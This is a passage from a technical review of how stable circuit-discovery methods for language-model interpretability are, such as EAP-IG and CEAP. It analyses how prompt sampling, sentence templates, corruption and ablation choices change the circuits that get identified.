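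The same calculation for every combination gives the following ranges.

| Task | Estimated prompts per bootstrap dataset | Estimated prompts per new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 280 to 355 | 1,400 to 6,000 |
| IOI | 80 to 135 | 520 to 765 |
| SVA | 145 to 180 | 260 to 765 |

Most of these estimates are less reliable than the one for GPT-2 on SVA. When the circuit changes between runs, that adds variance to its error, so the formula underestimates the dataset's size. This affects the bootstrap more because its circuits changed more. The formula can also overestimate the size of new datasets if the generator avoids repeating nouns, since that reduces the variance. Still, all eight comparisons agree in direction, including the one in which the circuit never changed.

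The inverse-rank model can be used to estimate roughly how much the difference in dataset size could matter. For Llama-3.2-1B on SVA, each bootstrap dataset has an estimated 157 prompts and each new dataset an estimated 492. The inverse-rank model predicts that this increase would raise the overlap from 0.66 to 0.79, and the measured value is 0.80. For the instruction-tuned version, the predicted rise is from 0.69 to 0.84, but the measured value is 0.77. Sample size alone could therefore explain most of the gap on SVA.

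On this reading, the average of 0.561 describes datasets of perhaps 100 to 350 prompts, and some of those datasets produced circuits that failed at the task. It isn't a general estimate of EAP-IG's stability, and it gives no reason to think that the bootstrap exaggerates instability. To test directly whether it does, one could generate a dataset, bootstrap it, and compare the overlap between the resulting circuits with the overlap between circuits from new datasets of the same size and source.

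### Redrawing 1,000 prompts within a template

Wu and colleagues ran a more controlled test, in which every sample had 1,000 prompts. For each task, they drew four samples without replacement from a pool of about 10,000 prompts. Even if they drew each sample independently, two samples would share only about 100 prompts on average, so the test is close to one with entirely new datasets. They ran EAP-IG on each sample, along with their own method, CEAP, which weights each gradient by the activation's actual movement. They then compared the circuits from all six pairs of samples.

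The experiment covered SVA, IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. Wu and colleagues analysed each template separately, so the results exclude variation from mixing sentence structures. They used 30 prompt types for SVA (15 sentence frames, each in a singular and a plural version), 14 for IOI and one for Greater-Than.

Wu and colleagues also fixed a target number of edges and repeated the comparison over a range of targets. This avoids one problem in the study by Méloux and colleagues, where circuits could differ in size because some samples needed more edges to connect the input to the output. Pruning can still make the final circuits smaller than the target, but Wu and colleagues report that the difference is usually small.

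CEAP's overlap was higher than or about equal to EAP-IG's. The comparison is fair at each circuit size, because both methods analysed the same samples and had the same chance overlap. The size of CEAP's advantage on any one template is less certain, because the six Jaccard values come from only four circuits. Each circuit appears in three of the six pairs, so one unusual sample can lower half of the values, and the standard deviation of the six values understates the uncertainty in their mean.

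#### Does a better ranking make circuits more stable?

Wu and colleagues attribute CEAP's stability to its more principled scores, and describe EAP-IG as a noisy version of CEAP. Their theorem doesn't establish that more principled scores lead to more stability. It concerns whether a method ranks edges in the order of their true effects, and a method can rank edges wrongly in the same way on every sample.

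In the toy model from earlier, CEAP with enough steps gives the y² branch its true effect of 1, while EAP-IG (inputs) gives it ⅔. If the activation follows the same curve on every prompt, EAP-IG's score is wrong by the same amount each time, and redrawing the prompts changes neither score. Now suppose the activation moves evenly along the path on half the prompts, with the same total effect. CEAP still gives a score of 1 on every prompt, but EAP-IG gives 1 on that half and ⅔ on the rest, so EAP-IG's average depends on how many of each kind the sample contains.

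CEAP should therefore be more stable when the shape of the path varies between prompts, which probably happens often in a real transformer. It could also be more stable because its scores are further apart near the cut-off, so that fewer edges change places even if each score varies just as much. Comparing the CV of individual edges under the two methods, along with the gaps between the edges' average scores, would separate these explanations.

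A useless method that always selected the same edges, regardless of the task, would also score a perfect 1 for overlap. Wu and colleagues checked for this by measuring how far each circuit's faithfulness was from 1. CEAP's circuits did well on this measure. In GPT-2 XL, they needed fewer edges than EAP-IG's to reproduce the model's behaviour on nearly all SVA templates, though the results for IOI and Greater-Than were inconclusive. CEAP's extra stability therefore doesn't appear to come from selecting irrelevant edges.

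### More stable circuits for animacy

EAP-IG can also produce stable circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B choose between nouns for living and non-living things. The clean prompts lead towards an animate noun ("The victim was examined by the"), and the corrupted prompts lead towards an inanimate one ("The victim was blinded by the").

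In each model, three samples of 500 prompt pairs gave similar circuits, with a Jaccard index between 0.8 and 1.0. They reached the same faithfulness with the same number of edges. These circuits were much larger than those of Méloux and colleagues. Reaching 85% faithfulness took 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 and between 7% and 13% in the other models. Two circuits of this size would have a Jaccard index of at most about 0.07 by chance, so chance explains little of the overlap.

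Several features of the study make stability more likely:

- **One sentence frame.** Every prompt has the form "The [noun] was [verb] by the", and the pairs combine the same nouns and verbs in many ways. Different samples therefore contain much of the same vocabulary.
- **Only successful prompts.** Punzo and colleagues kept pairs on which the model already preferred the right kind of noun for both prompts, which was 45 to 50% of the total. They then required a clear margin between the two prompts. This removes many of the weak examples on which an edge's effect might be small or reversed.
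- **A broad output metric.** The metric compares the average logit of more than 400 animate nouns with that of more than 400 inanimate ones. Averaging over so many words makes the score less sensitive to the model's preference for any particular word.

The samples also shared some prompts. Each model succeeded on fewer than 4,800 pairs, so two random samples of 500 would share at least 50 on average, and more once the margin requirement reduced the pool. This probably had only a small effect on the overlap between circuits. The restrictions on the prompts matter more because they limit the claim to successful completions of one kind of sentence. Within that population, 500 pairs seem to be enough for EAP-IG to select nearly the same edges each time.

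### Heads and neurons in protein models

Stability also depends on how finely a method divides the model. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) examined ESM-3 and ESM-C, two transformers trained on protein sequences. Each test sequence contained a segment that appeared twice, either exactly or with some changes. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy, and the model had to predict it using the other copy.

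One study scored attention heads and MLP layers instead of edges, using the same integrated-gradients approach as EAP-IG, and repeated the analysis five times with different sets of 500 sequences. In ESM-3, the circuit needed about 14% of heads and MLP layers to reach 85% faithfulness for sequences containing exact repeats, and 17% for those containing approximate repeats.

Because Méloux and colleagues had found so much variability, Pomerants and colleagues interpreted only the heads that their own runs consistently selected for approximate repeats. These were 149 of ESM-3's 1,152 heads and 102 of ESM-C's 648. If each head independently had a 15% chance of being selected in each run, fewer than one of ESM-3's heads would be expected to appear in all five runs.

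Most of the heads selected in ESM-3 seem to have recurred. The model has 1,200 heads and MLP layers in total, including one MLP in each of its 48 layers, so a circuit with 17% of these components contains about 204. Pomerants and colleagues report that the circuit includes most of the MLP layers. If it includes nearly all 48, about 160 of its components are heads, only slightly more than the 149 heads that recurred.

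Individual neurons inside the MLP layers were less consistent. In ESM-3, keeping about 3% of the neurons in each of the circuit's MLP layers recovered most of the circuit's performance, but only 1.7% of the model's neurons were consistently important across runs. If each run selected about 3% of all neurons, little more than half of those neurons recurred. A study of this model could therefore identify the important heads with more confidence than the important neurons, even when using the same sequences and attribution method for both.

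## Does the circuit depend on how prompts are worded and corrupted?

Redrawing prompts from the same generator leaves the target quantity unchanged, but choosing other sentence templates or corruptions changes it. When a population mixes several templates, and template t supplies a share w_t of the prompts, the target quantity for component e is a weighted average of its effects on each template:

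μ_e = Σ w_t μ_e,t, summed over the templates t

Suppose an edge has an average effect of −1.0 on one template and −0.2 on another. If a researcher uses only the first template, the estimate will approach −1.0 as the dataset grows. But if the claim covers both templates equally, the value to estimate is their mean, −0.6, and adding more prompts from the first template won't bring the estimate closer to it.

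### Changing only the names

The mildest change to a prompt replaces only the names. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran EAP repeatedly on IOI prompts that differed only in their names, such as Alice and Bob instead of John and Mary. The rule for finding the answer stayed the same, but the circuits differed between runs, and they overlapped less when more edges were kept. Chen and colleagues conclude that details irrelevant to the task affect EAP's results, and that EAP doesn't recover a stable mechanism.

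Sampling error could also explain the result. Putting new names in the same templates draws a new sample from the same population. Low-ranked edges often have higher CVs, so a larger circuit includes more edges whose rank depends on the sample. Larger circuits would then overlap less, as they did here. Chen and colleagues varied the circuit size but report no runs with larger datasets, so we can't tell whether averaging over more names would make the circuits agree. EAP's circuits also did the task much worse than ACDC's circuits of the same size, so the result is weak evidence about circuits that do the task well.

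### A circuit for every prompt

Rewording the sentence has a more systematic effect. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts per task, spread over the templates, and used CEAP to score every edge on each prompt separately. They then built a circuit for each prompt and compared every pair of circuits. In most cases they made the circuits large enough that faithfulness was on average within 0.2 of its ideal value of 1.

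For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups. Random variation between prompts can't explain this pattern, because it would lower the overlap within groups as well as between them. Wu and colleagues found the same two groups when they compared the full rankings of edges, so the split doesn't depend on the cut-off used to select edges.

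They report that circuits varied with the template on all three tasks, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, but some of this evidence is harder to interpret. For IOI in GPT-2 small, even circuits of 6,000 edges missed the 0.2 target, so they don't fully reproduce the behaviour. On Greater-Than, the circuits formed a continuum instead of separate clusters. All the Greater-Than prompts use the same sentence frame, and the "templates" appear to differ only in the tens digit of the starting year. Circuits can therefore change gradually with a prompt's content, even when its frame is fixed.

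### Is it the wording or the corruption?

The two SVA groups may reflect the corruption as well as the wording. The corrupted prompt changes the last word in six of the 15 sentence frames, such as "The teachers that the parent", and only an earlier part in the other nine, such as "The teacher from the parents".

Which word changes matters because GPT-2's activations at one word can't depend on later words. If only the last word changes, all activations at earlier words are identical on the clean and corrupted prompts, so patching them has no effect, and EAP, EAP-IG and CEAP give them scores of zero. If an earlier noun changes, attention heads have to carry information about it forward to where the model predicts the verb, and the edges involved can get high scores.

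Comparing only templates that change a word in the same position would separate the effect of wording from the effect of corruption. The IOI experiment comes close to this, since all 14 templates replace the second mention of the giver's name, and the circuits still varied with the template. The corruption therefore can't fully explain the variation, though it might account for much of the unusually sharp split on SVA.

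Wu and colleagues also tested whether a circuit found on one SVA prompt works on another. The corruption changes the beginning of one prompt, "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the end of the other, "The teachers the parent". The two circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared about 164, for a Jaccard index of 0.13. The table gives the probability of the right verbs minus that of the wrong ones.

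| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch…" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

Wu and colleagues interpret the negative number as evidence that the circuit pushes the model in the wrong direction. Testing that interpretation requires the full model's score on the corrupted prompt. All edges outside the circuit carry activations from that prompt, which should favour the wrong verbs, so even an empty circuit would probably produce a negative number. If the full model scored below −0.22 on the corrupted prompt, the borrowed circuit moved the output in the right direction, but not far enough. The result does show that the circuit failed to transfer. Transfer in the other direction was much more successful.

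### Families of prompts

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) found groups of similar circuits without using corrupted prompts. Their method, ACC++, traces what makes an attention head attend to a particular word. It divides the output of each earlier component into simple signals and uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal adds to the attention weight. It then removes the highest-scoring signals one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and ACC++ repeats the procedure for the earlier heads that produced them.

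Franco and colleagues created 3,000 IOI prompts from 15 wordings, with 100 prompts for each wording and order of names. In the order they call ABBA, the recipient comes first ("Mary and John went to the store, John gave"). In BABA, the giver comes first ("John and Mary went to the store, John gave"). They traced one circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly, and the three models they tested gave three different patterns:

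- **GPT-2 small** had two families, one for each order of names. The wording made little difference.
- **Pythia-160M** had a larger number of small families, which followed the wording. The order of names produced no consistent split.
- **Gemma 2 2B** showed only a weak tendency to separate the two orders. Circuits from the same template were hardly more alike than circuits from the dataset as a whole.

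The differences between prompts that matter in one model therefore may not be the same in another, even when the models are about the same size.

The families were clearest when an edge counted as shared only if both circuits used the same signal along it. Comparing only heads and MLPs, or only edges, gave weaker clusters. Head 9.9, for example, helps copy the recipient's name in both of GPT-2's families, but it receives very different signals in each. According to Franco and colleagues, BABA prompts lead four earlier heads to mark the recipient as the second item in a pair. That cue can't work on ABBA prompts, where the recipient comes first, so the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are only suggestive. Still, EAP scores could rank the same head highly for both orders without showing that its inputs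 differ.

Franco and colleagues traced IOI circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model, using prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by template and then by language, so a prompt's structure mattered more than its language, even though translation changes the wording far more than a new template does. Circuits also differed more between less closely related languages, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.88 for two measures of linguistic distance, but these come from only six pairs of languages.

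Researchers disagree about how far such variation undermines the idea of a task circuit. Wu and colleagues argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can express the task in an unlimited number of templates. Their argument holds only if new templates keep producing new circuits. In GPT-2 small, 30 combinations of wording and name order produced only two families of circuits, which would be easy to describe separately. But the 15 wordings are all close variants of one short story, so they are weak evidence of how many families ordinary text would produce.

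Wu and colleagues also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would make each circuit more uniform, but it would then be true by definition that the task has one circuit. Researchers would still need an independent way to predict which new prompts belong to the task.

### Do sparse models use one circuit for every template?

Training might lead a model to handle all templates the same way. Wu and colleagues tested this on code models that Leo Gao and colleagues had trained with most weights set to zero. This sparse training produces smaller task circuits, possibly because it merges the circuits for different templates.

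One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The other was to predict a colon and a new line after "else" but not after "elif", which needs a condition first. The table shows the mean Jaccard index between circuits from different templates. Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges, so random circuits would have an index of about 0.03.

| Model | Quotation marks | "else" and "elif" |
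|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million non-zero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million non-zero weights | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million non-zero weights | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The fairest comparison is between the dense model and the sparse one with 3.7 million non-zero weights, because their overall prediction errors are closest. Between these two, sparsity lowered the overlap on the first task and left it almost unchanged on the second. Among the sparse models, overlap rose as the number of non-zero weights fell. But the overlap between circuits for the two tasks also rose, to about the level found between templates of the quotation-mark task. With fewer weights, the models may be reusing the same components for many purposes. Wu and colleagues therefore find no strong evidence that sparsity solves the problem.

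### A stable circuit that no template uses

The dependence of circuits on the prompt template seems to conflict with the result of the paraphrasing test by Méloux and colleagues, in which the mean Jaccard index was about 0.80. Wu and colleagues nevertheless cite that work as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically.

The two studies can both be right because Wu and colleagues compare circuits from single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compare circuits from averages over whole datasets. If two datasets contain a similar mixture of templates, their averages can agree closely even when the templates use different edges.

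In the following invented example, half the prompts come from template A and half from template B. The numbers are average scores, and the selection rule keeps the two highest-scoring edges.

| Edge | Template A | Template B | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The circuit is edges 1 and 2 for template A, edges 3 and 4 for template B, and edges 5 and 6 for the mixture. The mixture's circuit shares no edges with either of the others, but it is stable. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 within each template and vary independently between edges, the gap between the mean scores of edges 6 and 1 is about 5.5 standard errors with 1,000 prompts, so redrawing the prompts would almost never change the circuit.

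The mixture's circuit also depends on the proportion of prompts that come from each template. If template A supplied 80% of the prompts, edges 1 and 2 would score 0.80 and 0.72, and the circuit would be the same as template A's. A generator that chooses equally among 15 templates gives each a weight of one fifteenth, whether or not people write sentences of each kind equally often.

Light paraphrasing could also explain the high overlap. In GPT-2 small, rewording an IOI prompt without changing the order of the names would probably leave it in the same family. Méloux and colleagues don't describe their paraphrases in enough detail to distinguish these explanations. Finding a circuit for each template and comparing it with the circuit for the whole dataset would distinguish them.

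Chen and colleagues found a case in which mixing templates changes the conclusion. Three edges in GPT-2 small, running from the input through MLP 0 and head 10.7 to the output, seemed indispensable for IOI only because the search required one circuit to handle both ABBA and BABA prompts. These three edges were enough to get 86.7% of IOI prompts right, and removing them from IOI circuits that the team had already found cut the average accuracy to 52.3%, little better than guessing between the two names. When the team banned all three edges and searched again with DiscoGP, a method that learns which edges to keep, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. But when it searched on ABBA and BABA prompts separately, it found small circuits that performed well on each order without any of the three edges.

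### Sampling by template

The law of total variance shows how much of the spread in an edge's scores comes from differences between templates. With S for the score on a prompt and T for its template:

Var(S) = E[Var(S | T)] + Var(E[S | T])

The first term is the average variance within templates, and the second is the variance of the templates' means. For edge 1 in the example, the variance within each template is 0.2² = 0.04. The template means, 1 and 0, are each 0.5 from the overall mean, so the variance between templates is 0.5² = 0.25. The total variance is 0.29, and 86% of it comes from the difference between templates.

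Mixing templates can also produce a high CV. Edge 1 has a CV of 1.08 in the mixture but only 0.2 within template A. Its scores look unreliable in the mixed dataset because the edge has a fairly predictable effect on template A and none on the other template. Some of the variability that Méloux and colleagues attribute to individual prompts or approximation noise could have a similar cause, wherever their datasets mix templates.

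If a researcher draws 100 prompts at random from the mixture, the number from template A will usually fall between 40 and 60. That alone can move edge 1's average between about 0.4 and 0.6. Stratified sampling avoids this by fixing the number from each template in advance, here at 50. Only the variation within templates then contributes to the sampling error:

- With random sampling, the standard error is √(0.29/100), or about 0.054.
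- With stratified sampling, it is √(0.04/100), or 0.020.

Random sampling would need 725 prompts to match the precision of 100 stratified ones. Stratifying also guarantees enough prompts to estimate a separate average for each template. Those averages are essential because the mixture's average, however precise, may not describe either template. If the template averages differ greatly, the researcher can report one circuit per template or per family.

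Stratified sampling works when the claim covers a known list of templates. If the claim is about IOI sentences in general, the templates are a sample too, and often a small one. Suppose an edge's average effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across all the templates people might use. With 15 randomly chosen templates, the standard error would be 0.5/√15, or about 0.13, even with a million prompts, and only adding templates would reduce it. In practice, researchers write templates by hand and make them similar, so the uncertainty about other sentences may be larger.

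### Corrupting prompts with noise

The same reasoning applies to corrupted prompts, since the population consists of clean and corrupted pairs. Zhang and Nanda showed in 2023 that corrupting a prompt by replacing a name can lead to a different conclusion about the same head than corrupting it with random noise. Méloux and colleagues varied the strength of the noise in GPT-2 small. They added Gaussian noise to the token embeddings at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5, then measured circuit error and the overlap between circuits.

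The coefficient of variation of the Jaccard index peaked at a corruption amplitude of about 0.2. Méloux and colleagues call this a critical regime and conclude that the circuit depends on the strength of the corruption. They recommend testing a range of amplitudes instead of just one.

The CV measures how much overlap varies between pairs of circuits relative to the mean, so it can peak at an amplitude where overlap isn't lowest. If every pair had a Jaccard index of 0.2, the CV would be zero, although the circuits would be very unstable. If half of the pairs had an index of 1 and the other half 0.2, the mean would be 0.6 and the CV 0.67. A high CV could arise when the method switches between a few distinct circuits from one run to the next. To judge stability at any amplitude, a reader needs the mean overlap as well as its CV.

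Very weak noise creates its own sampling problem. The metric responds almost linearly to small noise, so a noise vector and its opposite have nearly equal and opposite effects. Gaussian noise produces both equally often, so these effects cancel in the average, leaving only the effect of the curvature of the network's response. That remainder grows with the square of the noise amplitude, while the effect of a single draw grows in proportion to the amplitude. Reducing the amplitude from 0.1 to 0.01 would therefore make the CV of a typical score about 10 times as large, and the researcher would need about 100 times as many draws for the same relative precision. Without the extra draws, the ranking of edges would largely reflect which noise vectors were sampled.

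Replacing a word doesn't cause this cancellation, because the change always has a direction, such as from plural to singular. The resulting score is also easier to interpret, because changing a plural noun to a singular one changes its grammatical number, whereas noise disturbs everything the embedding represents. The effect of a given noise amplitude also depends on the size of the embeddings, so 0.2 has no special significance for other models.

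Instability at one noise amplitude doesn't show that the circuit changes between amplitudes. Two noise draws at 0.2 can give different circuits because the averages are imprecise, even if the quantities being estimated are the same at 0.2 and 0.5. To find out whether weak and strong noise involve different components, a researcher could average over enough draws to get a stable circuit at each amplitude, then measure how much the circuits overlap.

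## How much do the analyst's settings change the circuit?

Two researchers who use the same model and prompt pairs can still report different circuits if they choose different settings. One of these settings is the type of ablation, meaning what replaces a component's activation to remove its contribution. The swap of activations between clean and corrupted prompts used so far is one type.

| Choice | Common options | What it affects |
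|---|---|---|
| Score variant | EAP, either form of EAP-IG, RelP | How the method approximates the patching effect |
| Averaging | Mean or median over prompts | Whether the target is an average or a typical effect |
| Ablation | Corrupted activation, mean activation, zero, noise | What the component's normal activation is compared with |
| Output metric | Logit difference, probability difference, KL divergence | What counts as the behaviour |
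| Circuit size | A fixed number of edges, or enough to reach a set faithfulness | How far down the ranking the circuit goes |
| Selection rule | Top k edges, greedy search | Which high-scoring edges stay in |

A standard error computed by resampling prompts doesn't include the variation due to these choices. Suppose a head's average effect is −1.0 when the researcher replaces its clean activation with a corrupted one and −0.6 when they replace it with the mean, each with a standard error of 0.05. A researcher who uses corrupted activations will report an interval of about −1.1 to −0.9. Resampling the prompts won't produce a value near −0.6, because every resample uses the same ablation. To find the gap of 0.4, the researcher has to repeat the analysis with mean activations.

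### Seven combinations of settings for one model

Méloux and colleagues did this for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using seven combinations of settings on a single dataset for each task. They compared each circuit with a reference they call the median circuit, which is identical to at least one of the seven. They report the Jaccard index and the circuit sizes, which together determine how many edges two circuits share. In the table, "15 of 23 (0.417)" means that 15 of the circuit's 23 edges are also in the reference, giving a Jaccard index of 0.417. Adding scores ("sum") ranks edges in the same order as taking their mean.

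| Score variant, averaging, ablation | Greater-Than | IOI | SVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, corrupted | 15 of 23 (0.417) | 2 of 3 (0.286) | 15 of 18 (0.536) |
| EAP-IG (activations), sum, corrupted | 4 of 17 (0.098) | 2 of 12 (0.125) | 17 of 24 (0.531) |
| EAP-IG (inputs), median, corrupted | 3 of 10 (0.086) | 6 of 6 (1.000) | 21 of 21 (0.840) |
| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, mean | 28 of 28 (1.000) | 2 of 7 (0.182) | 24 of 24 (0.960) |
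| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, mean at each position | 14 of 33 (0.298) | 6 of 6 (1.000) | 21 of 22 (0.808) |
| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, corrupted | 16 of 16 (0.571) | 2 of 7 (0.182) | 25 of 25 (1.000) |
| Clean-corrupted, sum, corrupted | 13 of 16 (0.419) | 1 of 9 (0.071) | 15 of 16 (0.577) |

The lowest value, 0.071, comes from comparing a nine-edge circuit with a six-edge circuit. They share one of their 14 distinct edges. Every IOI circuit in the table disagrees with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so neither of these two circuits explains the behaviour.

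The value of 0.086 on Greater-Than comes from circuits of 10 and 28 edges that share three. Even if the larger circuit had contained all 10 edges of the smaller one, the index would have been only 10/28, or 0.36. In the same column, the circuit with a value of 0.571 has 16 edges, all of which are in the reference, even though the value suggests substantial disagreement. The lowest index for the base version of the model on IOI, 0.016, is even more misleading, because it compares a seven-edge reference with a 448-edge circuit that contains all seven edges.

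The row with 0.086 differs from the reference in both averaging and ablation, so the index alone can't show which of them matters. However, the rest of the column shows that the circuit found with "sum" and corrupted activations lies entirely inside the reference, while the circuit found with the median shares only three edges with it. These two circuits differ only in averaging, and they can share at most three edges, for an index of at most 0.13. In this case, switching from the sum to the median replaces most of the circuit.

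The same switch makes little difference elsewhere. On SVA, all 21 edges found with the median are also in the 25-edge circuit found with the sum. In GPT-2 small on IOI, EAP-IG (inputs) selects the same 20 edges with either kind of averaging. The selection is also the same when the mean activation replaces the corrupted one. Changing the score variant has a larger effect in GPT-2. Nine of the 12 edges in EAP's circuit are among those 20, but only one of the five edges in the EAP-IG (activations) circuit is. These GPT-2 circuits disagree with the full model on only 10 to 14% of prompts, so they are better evidence than the Llama IOI circuits.

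Sampling error also makes the settings harder to compare. With the settings unchanged, bootstrapping the prompts gave this model a mean overlap of only 0.33 on Greater-Than and 0.34 on IOI, so overlaps of 0.3 to 0.6 in the table are no worse than resampling alone produces. The two Greater-Than values below 0.1 are about two standard deviations below the bootstrap mean for that task, but the IOI value of 0.071 is only about one standard deviation below its mean. Repeating every setting on several datasets would show which differences persist.

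The errors on Greater-Than are also oddly uniform. All five circuits found with corrupted activations have an error of 0.20 and the same KL divergence to two digits, although some share very few edges. Perhaps quite different sets of edges perform the task equally well, or perhaps circuits this small barely change the output from what the model produces when every edge is corrupted. Measuring the error of an empty circuit would help distinguish between these explanations.

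### Two score variants on larger models

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that the score variant had a similarly large effect in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used EAP-IG and the relevance-based method RelP to score heads and MLP layers on 1,000 examples from each of six tasks. They kept the top 10% of components for each example, and the task's circuit included the components kept for at least half of the examples.

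The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a mean Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so the method affected the list of components more than the task did. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP layers made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits, so much of the overlap between tasks probably comes from MLP layers that score highly on almost any task.

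Li and Subramani's comparison of RelP and EAP-IG changes both how gradients are computed and which direction of patching is measured. Their RelP measures restoration, taking its gradient on the corrupted prompt, while their EAP-IG measures corruption. The two directions can give different results even with exact patching, so some of the difference between the methods may come from the direction. Running both methods in the same direction would separate the two causes.

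### The choice of ablation

Researchers were concerned about these settings before the work on resampling. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) listed six choices in an ablation experiment: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; what to replace the activations with; which word positions to ablate; in which direction to ablate; and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all six choices the same way.

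They then retested the 26-head IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had credited with 87% of the model's performance. Ablating edges instead of heads raised that figure substantially, to a median well above 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Replacing activations with those from another prompt instead of a mean lowered it, though the difference was not statistically significant for edges. Faithfulness rose when the mean was computed from more prompts. The mean activation is an estimate from a sample, and Wang and colleagues had computed it from only about seven prompts per template.

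The result also depended on whether Miller and colleagues averaged across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 138%. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages for the IOI circuit when they averaged last, because a few prompts where the full model's logit difference is small can produce very large ratios.

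The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct, as it does in a small transformer that researchers built from a known program instead of training. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries information to an attention head that uses only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another input preserves the position information, so the circuit doesn't need the edge, but it does need the edge under zero ablation, which destroys that information. Three discovery methods had appeared to make mistakes on this model because earlier researchers had judged them against the zero-ablation circuit. When Miller and colleagues used matching ablations for discovery and evaluation, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

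For IOI, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for those interested only in which name it outputs. Both questions are reasonable, but answering them means estimating different quantities.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that the type of ablation can affect a result more than the sample of prompts does. It ranks GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of ablating them one at a time, then measures how well the ranking picks out the backup heads for IOI. It uses AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5. Zero ablation scored 0.603 and mean ablation 0.753, while the reported uncertainty over four samples of prompts was at most 0.018. The paper's own conditional ranking, which is designed to find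 backups, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four types of ablation tested. This suggests that a method better suited to the question can also be less sensitive to the type of ablation.

A circuit that works under one ablation sometimes fails completely under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds circuits by swapping in corrupted activations and retests them with mean ablation. On a Python documentation completion task, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B dropped to an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise found that accuracy fell to 0.5% or less in Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters when they set all unselected edges to zero.

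Li and Subramani seem to contradict this, since their results barely depended on the type of ablation. Across 180 combinations of model, task and circuit, the accuracy lost under zero ablation correlated at 0.97 with the accuracy lost under mean ablation. But they ablated the circuit itself, a small part of the model, whereas a faithfulness test ablates everything else. *Circuit Condensation* reports a pattern consistent with sensitivity growing as researchers ablate more edges, which would reconcile the results.

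### Thousands of analyses of the same task

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a preregistered grid of analyses on GPT-2 small and IOI that varied seven settings together, because changing one at a time can't show how they combine. The settings were: the objective used to score edges, the ablation, the corruption, the evaluation metric, the threshold on that metric that determines circuit size, the prompt variant, and the random seed that selects the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale planned 18,480 specifications (combinations of settings), but every run with one of the seven scoring objectives crashed, leaving 15,840.

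Mahale wanted to find out whether circuits could support the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how large the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed). For 8,279 specifications, no circuit met the threshold, so only the other 7,561 produced a claim.

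Two randomly chosen specifications gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim was a distributed circuit in the early layers (41.1%), followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5%). Moving the boundaries between size classes changed the disagreement rate only slightly, to between 70% and 77%.

The median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.04, but differences in circuit size explain much of this low overlap. Circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. In 47% of pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other, so their index could not have exceeded 0.04 even if the larger circuit had contained every edge of the smaller. The median is therefore weak evidence that the analyses disagreed about which edges matter most.

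#### What fixing one setting achieves

Mahale next calculated how often claims differed between specifications that shared a given setting.

| Setting held fixed | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Scoring objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Corruption | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Prompt-sampling seed | 73.1% |

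Using the same metric reduces disagreement the most, but a majority of pairs still disagree. Fixing the seed lowers the disagreement rate by only 0.09 percentage points, so an interval based on redrawn prompts would miss nearly all of this disagreement.

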